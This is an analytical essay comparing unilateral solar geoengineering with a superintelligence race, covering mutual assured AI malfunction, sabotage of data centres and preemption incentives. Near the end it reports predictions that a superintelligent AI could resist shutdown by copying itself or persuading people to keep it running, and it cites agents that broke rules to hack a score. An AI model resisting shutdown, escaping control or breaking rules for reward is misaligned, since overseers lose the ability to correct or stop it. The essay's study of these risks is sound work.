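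The clash can still happen, because the two countries want different deals. B prefers the ban, under which it loses nothing, while A prefers shared deployment, and each may hold out, hoping the other gives way. A may also gamble that B is bluffing. With these numbers, going ahead is worth the risk if A is at least 70% sure that B won't respond. A ban can also leave the two countries slightly worse off overall, since their combined loss is 4.0 if neither acts, compared with 3.7 if B had no way to respond.

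In practice, a warming gas would not exactly cancel the effects of cooling particles. Particles dim the sunlight that drives evaporation, while greenhouse gases trap heat, so a planet with both, held at its original temperature, would get less rain on average than a planet with neither. The collection that Lazard edited notes that nobody can alter the temperature without changing the water cycle, and that climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would become wetter or drier. Releasing a warming gas might therefore not restore a country's monsoon.

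### A race to control the climate

A government may want geoengineering technology for strategic reasons even if it doesn't want a cooler planet. *The Janus dichotomy of solar geoengineering for the Canada-U.S. security relationship*, from the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence research group, places the race to control climate-altering technology alongside the competition over microchips and AI. *Avoiding Atmospheric Anarchy* describes a potential security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others feel less safe. It attributes this to four features of geoengineering: states can act independently, the cost is low, other states can't be sure what a deployment is for, and they may respond with counter-geoengineering.

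A country that feared its neighbour's cooling programme might, for example, build high-altitude planes to neutralise any particles it released. Those planes could also release cooling particles, so the neighbour could reasonably see them as the start of a rival programme. This misunderstanding would be dangerous even if neither country had released anything.

### Would states go to war over it?

Martin and Moore, a law professor and a political scientist, argue that other states might respond with force. Many governments already call climate change a threat to national security because it brings drought, flooding, hunger and displacement. Solar geoengineering that disrupted a monsoon could bring the same harms, and there would be a particular government to blame. States have long treated interference with their water as a reason for war. ENMOD restricts only hostile use, but a country whose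 harvest failed would care little whether the harm was intended.

The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the other state's consent only if the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence against an armed attack. The Council could declare a unilateral deployment a threat to peace, as it did with the Ebola epidemic in 2014, but a single veto would block this, as it could block action on an ENMOD complaint. Releasing particles is not an armed attack in the usual legal sense.

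Martin and Moore doubt that this would hold anyone back, because governments have repeatedly stretched the definition of self-defence to deal with new threats. Twenty years ago, few lawyers would have called a cyberattack an armed attack, but several Western governments now accept that it can be one if it does as much damage as conventional weapons. In the early 2000s, the United States claimed a right to attack states that were developing weapons of mass destruction, even if they were not about to use them. International lawyers almost unanimously rejected this claim, but the United States still invaded Iraq. Governments could make similar arguments about geoengineering, with more public pressure behind them because their own people's food would be at stake. The country doing the cooling could also claim to be saving its people from deadly heat.

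These precedents are good evidence that the law won't stop a strong state from attacking a weak one. But Martin and Moore assume that many countries could deploy alone, including poor ones. If Horton and colleagues are right that only the United States and China could continue over strong objections, the risk of war is smaller, because attacking either could start a nuclear war and weaker countries would probably give in to sanctions. War is then most likely between medium-strength neighbours that already distrust each other, such as India and Pakistan, which share the monsoon and both have nuclear weapons. The accusation wouldn't have to be correct, as Iran's complaint against Israel showed.

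The threat of retaliation might prevent deployment in the first place. According to a summary of the game-theory study from the London School of Economics (LSE), a would-be lone actor becomes more willing to cooperate because it knows a climate clash would hurt it badly. A government that expects others to bomb its airfields also has strong reason to negotiate first. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* allows for this but also warns that the ability to retaliate could destabilise international politics. The threat works much less well on a government that has just lost a hundred thousand people in a heatwave and expects another next summer than on one that is reasonably comfortable without geoengineering.

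### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race relies on a similar threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

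*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the paper, a country that had it alone might invent weapons faster than anyone could develop defences against them, and might even find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. The paper's most plausible route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one, so that a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

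A rival has reason to fear the project because the owner can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may threaten everyone's survival if the owner loses control. The rival will therefore try to stop the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this is feasible now because leading models depend on huge data centres and most laboratories have weak security.

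The rival would escalate in steps. It might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Since every government can foresee this escalation, none should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave roughly like this even without any agreement. They want governments to make the arrangement safer by telling each other what would trigger sabotage and by allowing inspections.

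MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas states under MAIM would threaten to strike before the other side had done anything violent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Martin and Moore expect self-defence to be stretched in a similar way in the case of geoengineering, since neither training a model nor releasing particles is an armed attack.

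*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares nuclear deterrence with a race to human-level AI. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. If it works, the attacker wins a prize worth V, and if it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D. A state should strike only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50%, the prize has to be worth more than 102. If the enemy hides its missiles so well that π falls to 1%, the prize has to be worth more than 10,000. A secure ability to retaliate therefore deters a first strike. The paper argues that the loser of an AI race would have no such ability, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Holding back is not safe either, because a country that did so would still suffer if the winner lost control of its AI.

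### Recognising a bid for dominance

AI systems take over AI research gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that no single step may seem serious enough to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a model can improve a great deal after its main training, and that developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less than the developers.

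Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is a good argument that threats don't need to be precise, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Everybody would notice if the grid failed, but a recursion would happen inside a data centre that looked unchanged from outside.

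AI developers' plans make a bid for dominance even harder to recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most leading AI companies intend to automate AI research. Chinese officials would have to decide whether an American company's ordinary research programme was such a bid by the United States, even if nobody in Washington had ordered it.

### Hitting the target

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the RAND research organisation, doubts that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is damaged can also go back to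 a saved copy. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that MAIM only has to give governments some years to negotiate something better. A partial attack could do this. If a project ran on a hundred equal sites and a rival destroyed eighty, a year's work would take five years on the remaining twenty, assuming the owner didn't rebuild. But destroying eighty data centres on a nuclear power's territory would start a war with it.

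### The incentive to strike early

A government that waits for certainty before attacking a rival's AI project may wait too long, because a rival that already has superintelligence could block the attack, but striking early may start a war over a harmless project. Mazarr and two colleagues therefore expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of catching up with its rivals or disrupting them. They argue that the race creates this danger and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it.

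Governments may never use force against a state that goes ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think governments might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. A race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

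Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while spreading out and hardening their own data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening data centres could look like a drastic escalation, but Mazarr thinks it removes the temptation to attack, much as hidden missile submarines did in the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, likewise prefer resilience to either winning the race or slowing it down.

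The two camps disagree mainly about how suddenly AI will improve. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country ever gets a chance to dominate the rest. If he is right, threats of sabotage add danger for little benefit. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into a permanent one, a government would find it very hard to keep a promise not to attack.

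The leading country could also try to make itself less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways for the United States to do this, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow. A rival would still need a way to check that the models followed those rules and that the US government couldn't secretly change them.

### Seeing it, reacting in time and undoing it

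Governments would find it hard to hide solar geoengineering on a scale that cooled the planet. They would need years to build the aircraft, and satellites that track volcanic particles would also detect artificial ones. A large AI data centre is just as visible, but other states cannot see what work is going on inside it.

The years it takes to build a fleet also leave time for every less drastic response. According to Lazard's collection, the planet could start to cool within months of the first flights, but objectors could still act while the effect was small. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, but MIRI finds it plausible that one could move too fast for a rival to recognise and respond to it. Even a year might be too short for sanctions to change a government's mind.

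Solar geoengineering is easy to stop in its first year but dangerous to stop after several decades, because the particles soon fall out while the greenhouse gases remain. If the particles had been offsetting 1 °C of warming, most of it could return within about ten years, roughly four times as fast as the planet is warming now, leaving farmers little time to adapt. Martin and Moore point out that this danger, known as termination shock, grows the longer a programme runs, so other countries may see it as a threat in itself. But it also protects the country doing the cooling. Bombing its airfields in the first year would have little effect on the climate, but in the thirtieth year the attacker would also suffer from the returning heat. Another country with suitable aircraft could prevent the rebound by resuming the flights within months.

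Stopping an AI project during training has no such side effect. After deployment, stopping it may be impossible, because anyone who has copied the weights can keep running the model. A superintelligent system might also resist. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch it off, because that would defeat almost any goal the system had. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They think people could stop it only before it reached superintelligence. Nobody has built such a system, so this is a prediction, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face have already shown that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a score.

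Governments have reason to act early against unilateral deployment of solar geoengineering or powerful AI. Building the aircraft for geoengineering would take years, so governments could try protest and sanctions before anyone considered force. With AI, a government might have to decide whether to sabotage a rival's program before it knew whether the rival was trying to gain dominance.
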